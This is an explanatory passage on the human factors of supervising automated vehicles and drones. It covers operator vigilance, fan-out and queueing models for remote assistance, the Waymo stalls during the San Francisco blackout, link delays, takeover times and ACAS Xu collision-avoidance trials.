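"Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control" (2013), by Mary Cummings and colleagues, reports an experiment in which participants supervised several simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The system needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and on average they were distracted almost half the time. This result makes it harder to see the Tempe driver as an unusually careless employee.

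But distraction didn't always make participants perform badly. The best performer was attentive for most of the session, but the runner-up scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it. This participant kept switching back to the task at regular intervals, which was enough to help the automation when needed. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

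Regular checks work if the vehicle can wait. A drone that needs a new search area can circle until its operator looks back, although this somewhat reduces mission performance. In Tempe, a five-second glance was too long. Because the same habit can be efficient in one job and lethal in another, an operator's average level of attention is a poor measure of safety unless the time available to respond is also known. Too much work causes different failures, which matter more when one person supervises many busy vehicles.

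### Remedies

After the crash, Uber installed cameras that monitored the safety driver's gaze in real time. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system alerted the driver and sent a report to a supervisor. If such a system had been used in Tempe with a three-second limit, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact, leaving roughly one second to look up, see the woman and brake hard, which might have been too late. But the safety driver had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. A supervisor who received a report for each could have stopped the trip long before the crash.

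Gaze monitoring is better at catching someone who is watching television than someone who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. The NTSB concluded only that the cameras, together with the return to two people per car, began to address the problem. Later results from Uber would have been hard to interpret anyway, because the company was testing only on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph when the NTSB published its findings.

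The half-hour limit that Bainbridge described is a clear reason to rotate operators, but companies have used much longer shifts. Before the Tempe crash, Uber required a break at least every four and a half hours of driving, and afterward it limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. Neither rule would have affected the crash, because the safety driver had been driving for about 45 minutes. Shorter shifts can help with tiredness and falling vigilance, but they do little about complacency, which persists after a break.

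Giving operators something else to do may keep them awake, but it also takes their attention away from watching. Uber's safety drivers had to look away from the road to record unusual events on a tablet. A company could instead plant fake hazards in a remote operator's video feed, to keep the operator searching and to measure how many hazards he or she catches. But people who expect frequent hazards will probably make more false overrides.

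A more promising option is to return the task to the operator for a while. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people monitor an automated engine display while they did other flight tasks. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then ran the engine task manually for ten minutes, and afterwards they detected significantly more failures than those whose task stayed automated. Manual control also gives the operator some practice. But the study was a laboratory simulation, and having a tired safety driver take over in traffic has its own risks.

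Better alerts are the remedy with the newest evidence. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested a vest with 40 small vibrating motors. Eighteen students and research staff at Cranfield University monitored a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone as up to three other vehicles converged on each. The vest vibrated at a point that indicated where each one was coming from. Participants did the task with screens only, with the vest only while the screens were off, and with both, then rated their own situation awareness. Higher scores are better:

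| | Screens only | Vest only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| Drone | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |

(For the car with both, the text of the study gives 23.7, which looks like an accidental repeat of the vest-only figure.)

Participants rated their awareness significantly higher with the vest, whether or not they also had screens. The vest didn't significantly change the workload they reported. Awareness was lower and workload higher when they monitored the drone than when they monitored the car. That could be because threats to the drone came from 14 positions at three heights, while threats to the car came from eight positions on the ground, but the vest's signals were also more complicated for the drone.

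These are ratings of how aware people felt. People with blank screens felt more aware than people who could see, which is a slight reason to doubt the ratings. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison in which scores on this questionnaire tracked confidence more closely than knowledge. Participants reported the number, position and order of the hazards after each trial, but Wang and colleagues don't say how accurate those reports were.

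The study also provides little evidence about boredom, because each trial had only about ten quiet seconds before a tone announced the hazard, so nobody had to stay vigilant for long. The vest could point to a hazard only because the simulation already contained its location. In Tempe, the software didn't recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before impact, so a vest that depended on it would have vibrated too late. A vest like this might help an operator respond, but only to hazards that the agent has recognised.

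Volvo's emergency braking didn't have this weakness, because it had its own sensors and software. In Volvo's simulation, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds if she did nothing. A backup that doesn't depend on human attention seems a better last defence against a sudden collision than any of the measures for keeping a person alert.

### A badly designed job

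This evidence does not show that people are useless around automated vehicles. The Tempe driver had to watch a system that nearly always works, touch nothing, and be ready to react within a couple of seconds, which is a very poor job to give a person. *What to Automate* (2013) attributes the losses of safety and performance that follow automation largely to designers who fix in advance what the machine does and how much control it has. Mercier and colleagues made much the same criticism of fixed levels.

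People do better when the job leaves them a decision to make. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they kept the final decision to release a weapon than under full automation. This fits Onnasch's meta-analysis, where the worst losses came when the machine took over the choice of action. But requiring consent for every routine manoeuvre would probably recreate the problem, because operators can approve out of habit.

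A remote assistant who answers requests from robotaxis doesn't have to spend hours watching for a failure, because the request itself gets the assistant's attention. Frequent requests also keep the relevant skills in practice. But the assistant may know nothing about the scene until the request arrives, and the car has to request help in time. In Tempe, Uber's software didn't request help until a fifth of a second before impact.

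## One operator for several vehicles

A remote assistant who only answers requests has free time between them, so companies assign each assistant more vehicles. Paying one operator per vehicle would save little over paying a driver, so much of the business case for robotaxis and delivery drones depends on sharing operators. Sharing works well as long as few vehicles need help at once.

### Neglect time and fan-out

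Neglect time is how long a vehicle performs acceptably without an operator's attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore acceptable performance. Together they determine fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can operate.

Suppose a drone can fly unattended for five minutes and then needs one minute of its operator's time. During those five minutes the operator can serve five other drones, which makes six including the first. In general,

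fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Either doubling the neglect time to ten minutes or halving the interaction time to 30 seconds would raise fan-out to 11. A better control screen can therefore increase the number of vehicles one operator can handle as much as a better autopilot can.

Six drones is the maximum because it assumes that the operator never takes a break and that the drones need help one after another. If they need help at random moments, with the same averages, a drone waits about 85 seconds on average for the operator in a standard queueing model. The operator is still idle almost a fifth of the time in this model, because requests bunch together at some moments and leave gaps at others.

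Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, argued that the simple formula overestimates capacity because it leaves out waiting. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator serves another one. It may wait while the operator reorients, which means working out where this drone is and what it was doing. It may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs anything. Cummings and Mitchell added all this waiting to the interaction time:

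fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the invented example, if each source of waiting adds 20 seconds, the operator can serve only three drones, because 300 ÷ 120 + 1 is 3.5. Including the waits cut predicted capacity by up to 67% in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, and most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. More automation shortens the queue but doesn't make the operator notice problems, and capacity still fell by 36% when the drones handled routine work and the operator dealt only with exceptions.

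### Five, ten and fifteen drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared a fan-out estimate with what pilots could actually manage. Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, supervised simulated drones inspecting five buildings in a city centre. Each pilot wore a headset showing a miniature model of the site with the drones moving around it. The drones chose their own routes, but pilots could change a route or fly one drone by hand while the others carried on. When a drone lost its GPS signal, it stopped and needed the pilot's help.

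Xu and colleagues estimated fan-out from the timings of three earlier test pilots. Sending a recharged drone back up took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand took 38, and planning a new route took 51. Each drone needed one of these interactions about every 263 seconds, and the average interaction took about 25 seconds, so fan-out was 10.6. (They divided the whole interval between interactions by the interaction time, so their formula has no "plus one".) On these figures, five drones would take up 47% of a pilot's time, ten would take 94%, and fifteen would take 141%.

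Each pilot then flew a seven-minute mission with each fleet size. Xu and colleagues paused every mission three times, hid the display and asked the pilot about the situation, such as how many drones had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
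| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the fleet | 198 | 382 | 482 |

(The last row is the per-drone average multiplied by the number of drones.)

Pilots' awareness of the drones' safety fell sharply between five and ten drones, although the fan-out estimate put ten within a pilot's capacity. Fan-out measures whether the operator has enough time to serve every vehicle. An operator who is busy 94% of the time may serve them all without knowing which drone is about to be in danger.

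The larger fleets improved mission performance by covering more of the site, but they reduced what the pilot knew about hazards. The drop in coverage per drone at fifteen drones is only weak evidence that the pilot was overloaded. The site had 532 inspection points, so if each point counted once, even a perfect pilot could average at most 35.5 points per drone with fifteen drones, which is below the ten-drone average.

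Pilots also changed how they worked. With five drones, one pilot had time to choose which buildings to finish first, but with fifteen he concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Another pilot placed waypoints before take-off to avoid chaos later.

Six pilots are too few to establish a limit, and their scores varied a lot. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 drones an upper bound, because transmission delays and poor video would lengthen interactions in real flights. They consider five to ten more practical. Most of the professionals thought five was realistic for actual work.

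### When the number of vehicles changes

An operator's fleet can grow or shrink during a shift, as vehicles fail or a colleague goes on break. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the previous number of drones affects how hard the current number feels. In two online studies with 34 participants in total, people watched seven-second clips of flocks of 4 to 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload.

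Just after the flock grew by two or four drones, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when its size hadn't changed. Just after it shrank by two, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort carried over. These small changes had little effect on accuracy, but accuracy fell when the flock grew by eight and rose when it shrank by eight.

Hunt and colleagues predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level, but the differences in workload disappeared with larger changes. They interpret this as a mental "reset" that supports the prediction, but the workload ratings seem to contradict it as originally worded. They also acknowledge that software could do most of this watching, and that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and handling new problems. So the study gives only a fairly weak reason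 to hand over vehicles a few at a time.

### A hundred robots

In trials run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one human commander supervised a swarm of about a hundred aerial drones and ground robots at a US Army urban training site. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported their team's results in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

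This doesn't contradict FleetScape, because the commander mostly gave orders to groups. A single order to surround a building occupies many robots, which divide the positions among themselves. Fan-out assumes that the operator serves each vehicle separately, so it is of little use for an order that directs thirty at once. A swarm can also lose a few robots and still finish its mission, but a robotaxi company can't accept the loss of a few passengers. And the result comes from one highly trained team, so it is better evidence that such supervision is possible than that it is dependable.

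Hunt and colleagues point out that the number of robots one operator can manage varies too much with the task, the controls and the robots' behaviour for a universal limit to make sense. Five drones that each need a different decision can be harder to supervise than a hundred robots that follow one order.

### Remote assistance as a queue

Robotaxi companies pool their remote assistants, so a car's request can go to any qualified worker who is free. The useful comparison is therefore between the number of requests that arrive each hour and the number the whole team can answer in that time.

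In this subsection, "agent" means a remote assistant, as it does at Waymo, not the vehicle's software. Suppose a company has 20 agents on duty and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Each agent can answer 120 requests an hour, so the team can answer 2,400. If 1,200 requests arrive each hour at random moments, half the team is free on average and fewer than one request in 200 has to wait. Even at 2,160 requests an hour, or 90% of capacity, the average wait is only about eight seconds.

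At 3,600 requests an hour, the queue grows by 1,200 an hour. After 30 minutes, 600 vehicles are waiting, and a new request waits about 15 minutes for an agent. If requests then fall to 1,200 an hour, the team needs another half hour to clear the backlog, so half an hour of excess demand disrupts service for an hour.

This example leaves out two effects. A car that is already waiting may not send new requests, which slows the growth of the queue. But a stopped car can block others, which may then need help too.

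The eight-second wait at 90% of capacity is dangerous because it lets a company run close to its limit for months with excellent response times and no sign of a problem. This is safe while requests are independent, with one car's confusing junction unrelated to another's. But when a single event confuses hundreds of cars at once, the average number of requests per car no longer predicts how long they will wait for an operator.

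### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city, and Waymo cars stopped in junctions and traffic lanes.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's cars were already programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that they have made the safest choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment and reports that they worked during smaller outages. That day its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully. But the outage also caused a spike in requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

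Waymo was only partly responsible for the congestion. Police had to direct traffic by hand at major junctions, and the city advised residents to stay at home. As the outage continued, Waymo suspended its service in the area, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves.

City officials described the effects at a hearing on March 2, 2026. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled. (School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says only "hundreds".) People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and first responders handled at least two of those retrievals. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

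The backlog also delayed first responders, who had to wait for Waymo just as the robotaxis in their way did. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had slowed its answers on the hotline that first responders call about its cars. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city.

### The confirmation rule, staffing and the network

Soon after the blackout, Bryant Walker Smith suggested several explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, which he labelled as speculation. The power cut could have taken down the wireless network, so that no help could reach the cars. The cars could have received advice and rejected it as unsafe. Or Waymo could have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its capacity. Without such a system, delays can be much longer than a staff shortage alone would cause.

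Waymo's account mostly supports the explanation that requests backed up, and the confirmation rule is the best-documented cause. The rule made cars request confirmation for a manoeuvre they already had instructions for, when hundreds of them were in the same situation. This increased the number of requests but not the number of people answering them. Waymo has an interest in blaming something it can fix with a software update, but the explanation also reflects badly on the company, because a dark traffic light is a very predictable problem.

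The number of remote operators limited how large a surge of requests Waymo could handle. Waymo declined to tell the city its ratio of operators to cars, or when it would expand its capacity, so nobody outside the company can calculate how short of staff it was. It later reported having about 70 agents worldwide. If all 70 had served only the 1,500 stalled cars, and each request had taken 30 seconds (a figure chosen for illustration), each car could have had an answer about every 11 minutes. A car driving through a blacked-out district might reach another dark signal within a minute or two. Cars didn't ask for help at every signal, but a company that relied on staffing alone to handle such surges would need a very large team with almost nothing to do on ordinary days.

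The mobile network's contribution is unknown. Waymo didn't mention the network in its post, and the spike in requests implies that many of them got through, so communications probably didn't fail completely. But a slow or patchy connection could have made each request take longer, reducing the number each agent could answer.

The effects of these causes also multiply. If the confirmation rule tripled the number of requests and a poor connection doubled the time each one took, the same team would have six times the work. Removing either cause might have kept the queue short, so dividing the blame into percentages would be a mistake.

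Where the cars waited also mattered, because a car stopped at the kerb delays its passenger, while one stopped in a junction can delay an ambulance. Smith argues that a system is arguably not Level 4 if it simply pauses in a live traffic lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't, because a Level 4 system should reach a safe state without help. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam can require moving the cars in a particular order, which assistants may not see if they handle each request separately.

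### What Waymo changed

After the blackout, Waymo began giving all its cars information about regional power cuts so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders, which more than 25,000 had already taken. By the hearing, it had added training for its hotline staff and a system for deciding which problems to handle first.

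Reducing unnecessary requests is probably the best of these changes, because it helps immediately and takes no staff time. But it also removes a human check. If assistants had been catching dangerous mistakes at dark signals, cars will now make some of those mistakes. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the software handles dark signals well, but Waymo didn't say how many of those crossings an assistant had confirmed or how often assistants had told a car to wait, so the value of the check is unknown.

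An update about power cuts also doesn't help with other events that confuse many cars at once. DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* that traffic jams on July 4 had added to public scrutiny of self-driving cars in the city. Cummings predicts in *What happens when robotaxis meet motorcades in DC?* (Colorado Politics, 2026) that there will be severe traffic jams if Waymo launches in Washington, where motorcades, protests and road closures are routine. Waymo responds that its cars have driven more than 300,000 miles there autonomously with a trained person behind the wheel. That should help the software learn the streets, but it is a poor test of the queue for remote help, because the person in the car can step in.

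### Staffing ratios

Waymo's ratio of one agent to 43 cars is based on the whole fleet, including parked and charging cars, so each agent has fewer than 43 moving cars to help. The 70 agents on duty include the emergency team.

The same figures limit how much help the cars can be getting. Waymo's *Advice, not control: the role of remote assistance* (2026) reports more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were never idle, they could spend at most about 106 seconds on the average ride. The true figure is probably much lower, because if the agents were always busy, long queues would form every day. This rough limit is useful because the seven companies that Markey questioned keep their intervention rates secret, though it can't distinguish one long intervention from many short ones.

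About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in the Philippines, according to Axios. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) lists four centres, two of them in Philippine cities. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas, and that it requires them to hold a local driving licence but not an American one. The office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ between countries. The concern is fair, but employing people in the United States does not rule out errors either, since the worker who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan.

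The office compared the companies' locations, licences and transmission delays, but its report gives no vehicles-per-operator figures for any of them. It also found that no federal standards govern these operations. Human Progress says that Chinese regulators, by contrast, long required roughly one remote operator for every three vehicles, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, but have since loosened the requirement.

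A fixed ratio of assistants to cars is easy to enforce but is a crude measure of safety. One assistant may be enough for 43 cars on a quiet day but too few for ten in a blackout. A limit on how long a stopped car may wait for an answer would address the danger more directly, especially if companies had to meet it in a simulated emergency. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) describes proposed federal standards meant to stop robotaxis from blocking emergency crews. Standards like these target the harm and let companies choose between adding staff, reducing requests and finding better places to stop.

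### Aircraft per pilot

American aviation law sets a much stricter ratio by default. Under Part 107, the Federal Aviation Administration's main rule for small commercial drones, a person may pilot only one drone at a time. The FAA can waive this limit, and does so for drone light shows. Pilots must also generally keep the drone in sight, which also makes it hard to run a large fleet.

The proposed Part 108 rule would make flights beyond the pilot's line of sight routine. National Law Review's *Drone Farms and Sky Rights* describes it as a shift from regulating individual pilots to authorising organisations responsible for their own safety management and oversight. That approach suits a shared control room better than a rule written for one pilot and one aircraft. But Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on December 3, 2026 that the rule was still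 under federal review.

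## Reaction time, transmission delay and lost links

An operator who closely watches a single vehicle can still respond too late. The vehicle's sensors have to detect a hazard and send the picture to the operator, who has to notice the hazard, understand it and decide what to do. The command then has to travel back to the vehicle, which has to carry it out. All these steps have to be finished before it is too late to avoid the hazard, and the time available for them is called the time budget.

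At 50 km/h, a car covers almost 14 metres a second. Suppose a remote driver's video takes 0.15 seconds to arrive, the driver reacts in 1.5 seconds, and the command takes another 0.15 seconds to reach the car. The car travels 25 metres before it starts to brake. Hard braking takes about 14 metres more, so the car needs 39 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead, the car will still be travelling at about 40 km/h when it reaches them. Software in the car that starts braking after half a second would stop it in about 21 metres.

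The 1.5-second figure applies to a remote driver who is already following the scene. Someone who has just connected to the car must first work out which lane it is in, what everyone else on the road is doing and why the car needs help.

| Time spent reconstructing the scene | Time before braking | Distance before braking | Distance to a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 seconds | 25 m | 39 m |
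| 5 seconds | 6.8 seconds | 94 m | 108 m |
| 10 seconds | 11.8 seconds | 164 m | 178 m |

Hazards on a city street rarely appear with that much warning. A faster network would barely help, because even an instant connection would shorten the distance in each row by only four metres.

### Delay on the link

The companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned report quite different delays. The figures below come from his office's report, and a dash means the report gives no number.

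| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms to the operator, 80 ms back | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |

Tesla gave the office no figures, although it is the company whose staff may drive a car remotely. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, gave none either. Aurora replied that a truck stays safe if nobody answers its request, because the truck can pull off the freeway by itself.

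Waymo's numbers are medians, so half of its messages take longer, and the slowest could take much longer. A connection with a median delay of 150 milliseconds could still freeze for three seconds once an hour, and a freeze like that is more dangerous for a remote driver than the typical delay.

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In its earlier letter to the companies, the office said only that such a delay was enough to reduce driving performance. It also says no research has identified an equivalent limit for remote assistance.

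The office also criticises Waymo for using overseas staff, whose delay is two-thirds longer. In its reply to Markey, Waymo argues that network distance matters more than physical distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. The round trip to the overseas staff still takes about 0.2 seconds longer. That would handicap a remote driver, since a car at 50 km/h covers nearly three metres in that time. It matters much less when a stationary car is waiting several seconds for a person to think.

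Low speed is the obvious way to make remote driving tolerable. Tesla told Markey that its staff can take control only when a car is moving at 2 mph or less, and that its software checks the quality of the connection before it accepts commands. At the 10 mph maximum, a car travels eight metres during the delays in the first example, instead of 25. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

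### How long people take to take over

Most measurements of human response time come from people sitting in the vehicle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval between a warning or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button.

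The studies' 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. The mean was 2.25 seconds in highly urgent situations and 3.95 when there was little urgency. Takeover time therefore depends on both how fast people can act and how soon they think they need to.

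Within the same experiment, drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Having their eyes closed added 1.19 seconds, and replacing a purely visual warning with a sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds, though few studies tested either of these. Drivers were also one second faster the second time they took over, which is a concern for anyone who relies on these results because drivers usually haven't practised before their first real emergency.

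An average reaction time is a poor basis for a safety limit. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warned that individual drivers could take much longer than the means, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution. In the studies that reported both a mean and a median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If individual times follow a log-normal distribution, as reaction times often do, with that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds, then roughly 40% of drivers are slower than the mean, one in 20 takes more than about 5.3 seconds, and one in 100 takes more than about 7.4 seconds.

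These numbers fit the older reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss. According to one, less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and according to another, ten seconds is adequate.

Even the slowest takeover times may understate how long drivers need to regain control, because timing stops when the driver first touches a control. A driver can brake within two seconds and still not understand what is happening. Martens and Zhang point out that the meta-analysis covered the speed of takeovers, not their quality. Almost all of the studies took place in simulators, and only five used real cars.

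### Joining from a control room

A remote operator who joins partway through a trip starts with less information than a driver who looks up from a phone. The driver can feel the car move, knows roughly which road it is on and can glance in any direction. Shi and colleagues divide the remote operator's work into sensing, planning and acting, and the sensing depends entirely on what the vehicle transmits and the workstation displays. Adding 2.72 seconds to the network delay would therefore give a bad estimate of a remote operator's response time.

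The robotaxi companies have published little about how quickly their remote assistants respond. Waymo told Senator Markey that advice reaches a car, on average, "a matter of seconds" after the car requests it, including transmission and the assistant's thinking time. It gave no exact average and no figure for the slow cases. Some requests are very simple, such as whether the car is clean, so a single average would hide the difference between these and requests about a blocked road.

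The scene keeps changing while the person is thinking. A cyclist riding at 20 km/h covers almost 28 metres in five seconds. Waymo has published a video in which a remote assistant suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter it. The advice was reasonable, but the car still had to check it against the road when it was about to move.

### Collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft

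Aviation has divided this work between people and machines more carefully than the car industry has. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot aboard to look out for other traffic, so it needs a detect-and-avoid system, which tracks nearby aircraft with radar and radio signals and proposes a way around them.

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of collision-avoidance systems and is the version for larger unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled each encounter as a decision problem under uncertainty. The sensors give an imperfect estimate of the other aircraft's position, and every manoeuvre carries a penalty and changes the probability of a collision. The designers solved the problem in advance and stored the value of each action in about five gigabytes of tables, so in flight the software mainly looks up these values.

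*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) describes how the system alerts the remote pilot in two steps. The first, called "remain well clear" guidance, comes a few minutes before the aircraft would meet. It shows which manoeuvres to avoid, such as turning right by more than 37.5 degrees or climbing faster than 500 feet a minute. The pilot then chooses a manoeuvre and normally asks air traffic control for clearance.

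If a collision still threatens, the system issues a resolution advisory, a direct instruction such as "climb" or "turn left". The pilot doesn't need clearance to follow it, and should respond to the first advisory within five seconds and to later ones within two and a half.

Unmanned aircraft often need this warning earlier than airliners do. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that the systems for unmanned aircraft use gentler climbs and descents because these aircraft are less manoeuvrable. It also reports that changing speed does little to prevent a collision at the last moment but may help keep aircraft apart when there is more time.

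#### What remote pilots did

In 2020, Rorie and colleagues ran simulator trials of an early version of ACAS Xu. Stroeve and colleagues report that pilots in these trials took 17 seconds on average to respond to the early guidance, including the conversation with air traffic control. They responded to advisories in about 2.8 seconds on average, well within the target, but individual responses ranged from under one second to more than ten.

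Two drones flying towards each other at 120 knots each get about 123 metres closer every second. In 2.8 seconds they come 350 metres closer, and in ten seconds more than 1.2 kilometres. The technical standard also allows up to one second of delay on the link in each direction and half a second for the display. That total of 2.5 seconds would bring the drones another 310 metres closer.

The pilots complied with 94% of the machine's climb and descend advisories and 94% of its first turn advisories. They complied with fewer than half of the turn advisories from the fourth update onward, apparently because the instructions changed so often. Some also lost safe separation through their own mistakes, by returning to their route too soon, choosing a poor manoeuvre or spending too long talking to air traffic control.

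#### What the simulations found

Stroeve and colleagues then built a model of a remote pilot and simulated 72 encounters between two drones that both had ACAS Xu and would collide if neither manoeuvred. In some runs the total delay was mostly 4.5 seconds, and in others the pilots took ten seconds more to get clearance. The table gives the results for runs with perfect sensors in which the pilots both turned the drones and changed their height. A near collision means passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

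| What the pilots followed | Waited for clearance | Lost safe separation | Any near collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early guidance only | No | 2.8% | No |
| Early guidance only | Yes | 9.7% | Yes |
| Guidance and advisories | No | 1.4% | No |
| Guidance and advisories | Yes | 8.3% | No |
| Advisories only | No | 75% | No |

Ten seconds of conversation more than tripled losses of safe separation. The last-resort advisories kept the late cases from becoming near collisions, but pilots who waited for an advisory before acting lost safe separation in three-quarters of encounters. The early step, which gives the pilot time to think, is therefore worth having.

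These results depend on the set-up. When Stroeve and colleagues added realistic sensor errors, separation mostly improved, but near collisions appeared among pilots who responded promptly using only turns. They caution that 72 encounters are far too few to validate the system.

A quicker response wasn't always better. In one encounter, the drones got past each other when their pilots waited for clearance. With the shorter delay, both drones kept swerving away and turning back, and they still hadn't passed each other when the simulation ended, five minutes after they should have met. Engineers call this a livelock. It can happen because the early guidance doesn't coordinate the two aircraft, so their prompt responses can cancel each other out. Sensor errors broke the livelock in seven of ten runs. Stroeve and colleagues think real pilots would be unlikely to behave this way, but an autopilot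 that followed the guidance literally might.

#### Automatic or manual response

The last-resort advisories, by contrast, are coordinated, and the case for automating the response to them is stronger. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) describes ACAS Xu as supporting either a remote pilot's response or an automated one. An autopilot can carry out the advisory at once, and the pilot can still override it.

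Stroeve and colleagues simulated a pilot in every run, so their results don't show how many collisions automation would prevent. The measured times suggest that an autopilot would help by eliminating the 2.8 seconds, the much longer delays of the slowest pilots and both trips over the link. It would also follow the fifth turn advisory as reliably as the first. But it would carry out a mistaken advisory just as reliably, when a pilot might have questioned it.

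### The Santa Monica collision

A robotaxi crash on January 23, 2026, eleven days after the Austin school bus case, shows the same division by time. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite direction and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it.

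The Waymo braked by itself but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

At 17 mph, the car would have travelled almost 14 metres in the 1.8 seconds from the first example before it began to brake. A remote assistant who first had to open the video feed would have seen only the aftermath. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't use requests for help to avoid collisions, and that its cars brake and take evasive action on their own. A person was better suited to the emergency call, because it involved judging whether a child might be hurt and explaining the situation to someone else.

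The car's quick braking didn't prevent the crash, and the NTSB hadn't yet determined the probable cause. 17 mph may have been too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school, about 12 metres beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. If so, a person could have helped by setting a lower speed around the school before the car arrived.

### When the link fails

If the link fails, the operator can't respond at all, so every remotely supervised vehicle needs a plan for a lost link. The main options each have a weakness:

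| Behaviour | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the mission | A drone passes behind a hill for a few seconds | The operator wanted to call the mission off |
| Loiter, by circling or hovering | The link will probably return soon | The battery is low |
| Return to the launch point | The drone has a clear route and enough energy | A headwind or a new obstacle lies on the way |
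| Land | A safe site is close | The drone is above a crowd or open water |
| Stop | A ground robot is in an empty field | A car is in a traffic lane or on a level crossing |

A drone that loses its link can circle while it waits for the link to return, then fly home if it doesn't. If the drone has 12 minutes of battery left, needs five to fly home and keeps two in reserve, it can circle for up to five minutes before it must leave.

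The designer must also decide how long a silence counts as a lost link. If the limit is half a second, brief network dropouts will keep interrupting the mission. If it is ten seconds, a drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres before it reacts. Late commands cause trouble too, because an instruction to turn left may have been meant for the previous junction. May Mobility told Markey that its system blocks expired commands.

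Robotaxi companies mostly have their cars stop in some way when the connection is lost. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. If Motional's cars lose the connection during a request, they move to a safe position or stay in one. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis can pull over without any connection.

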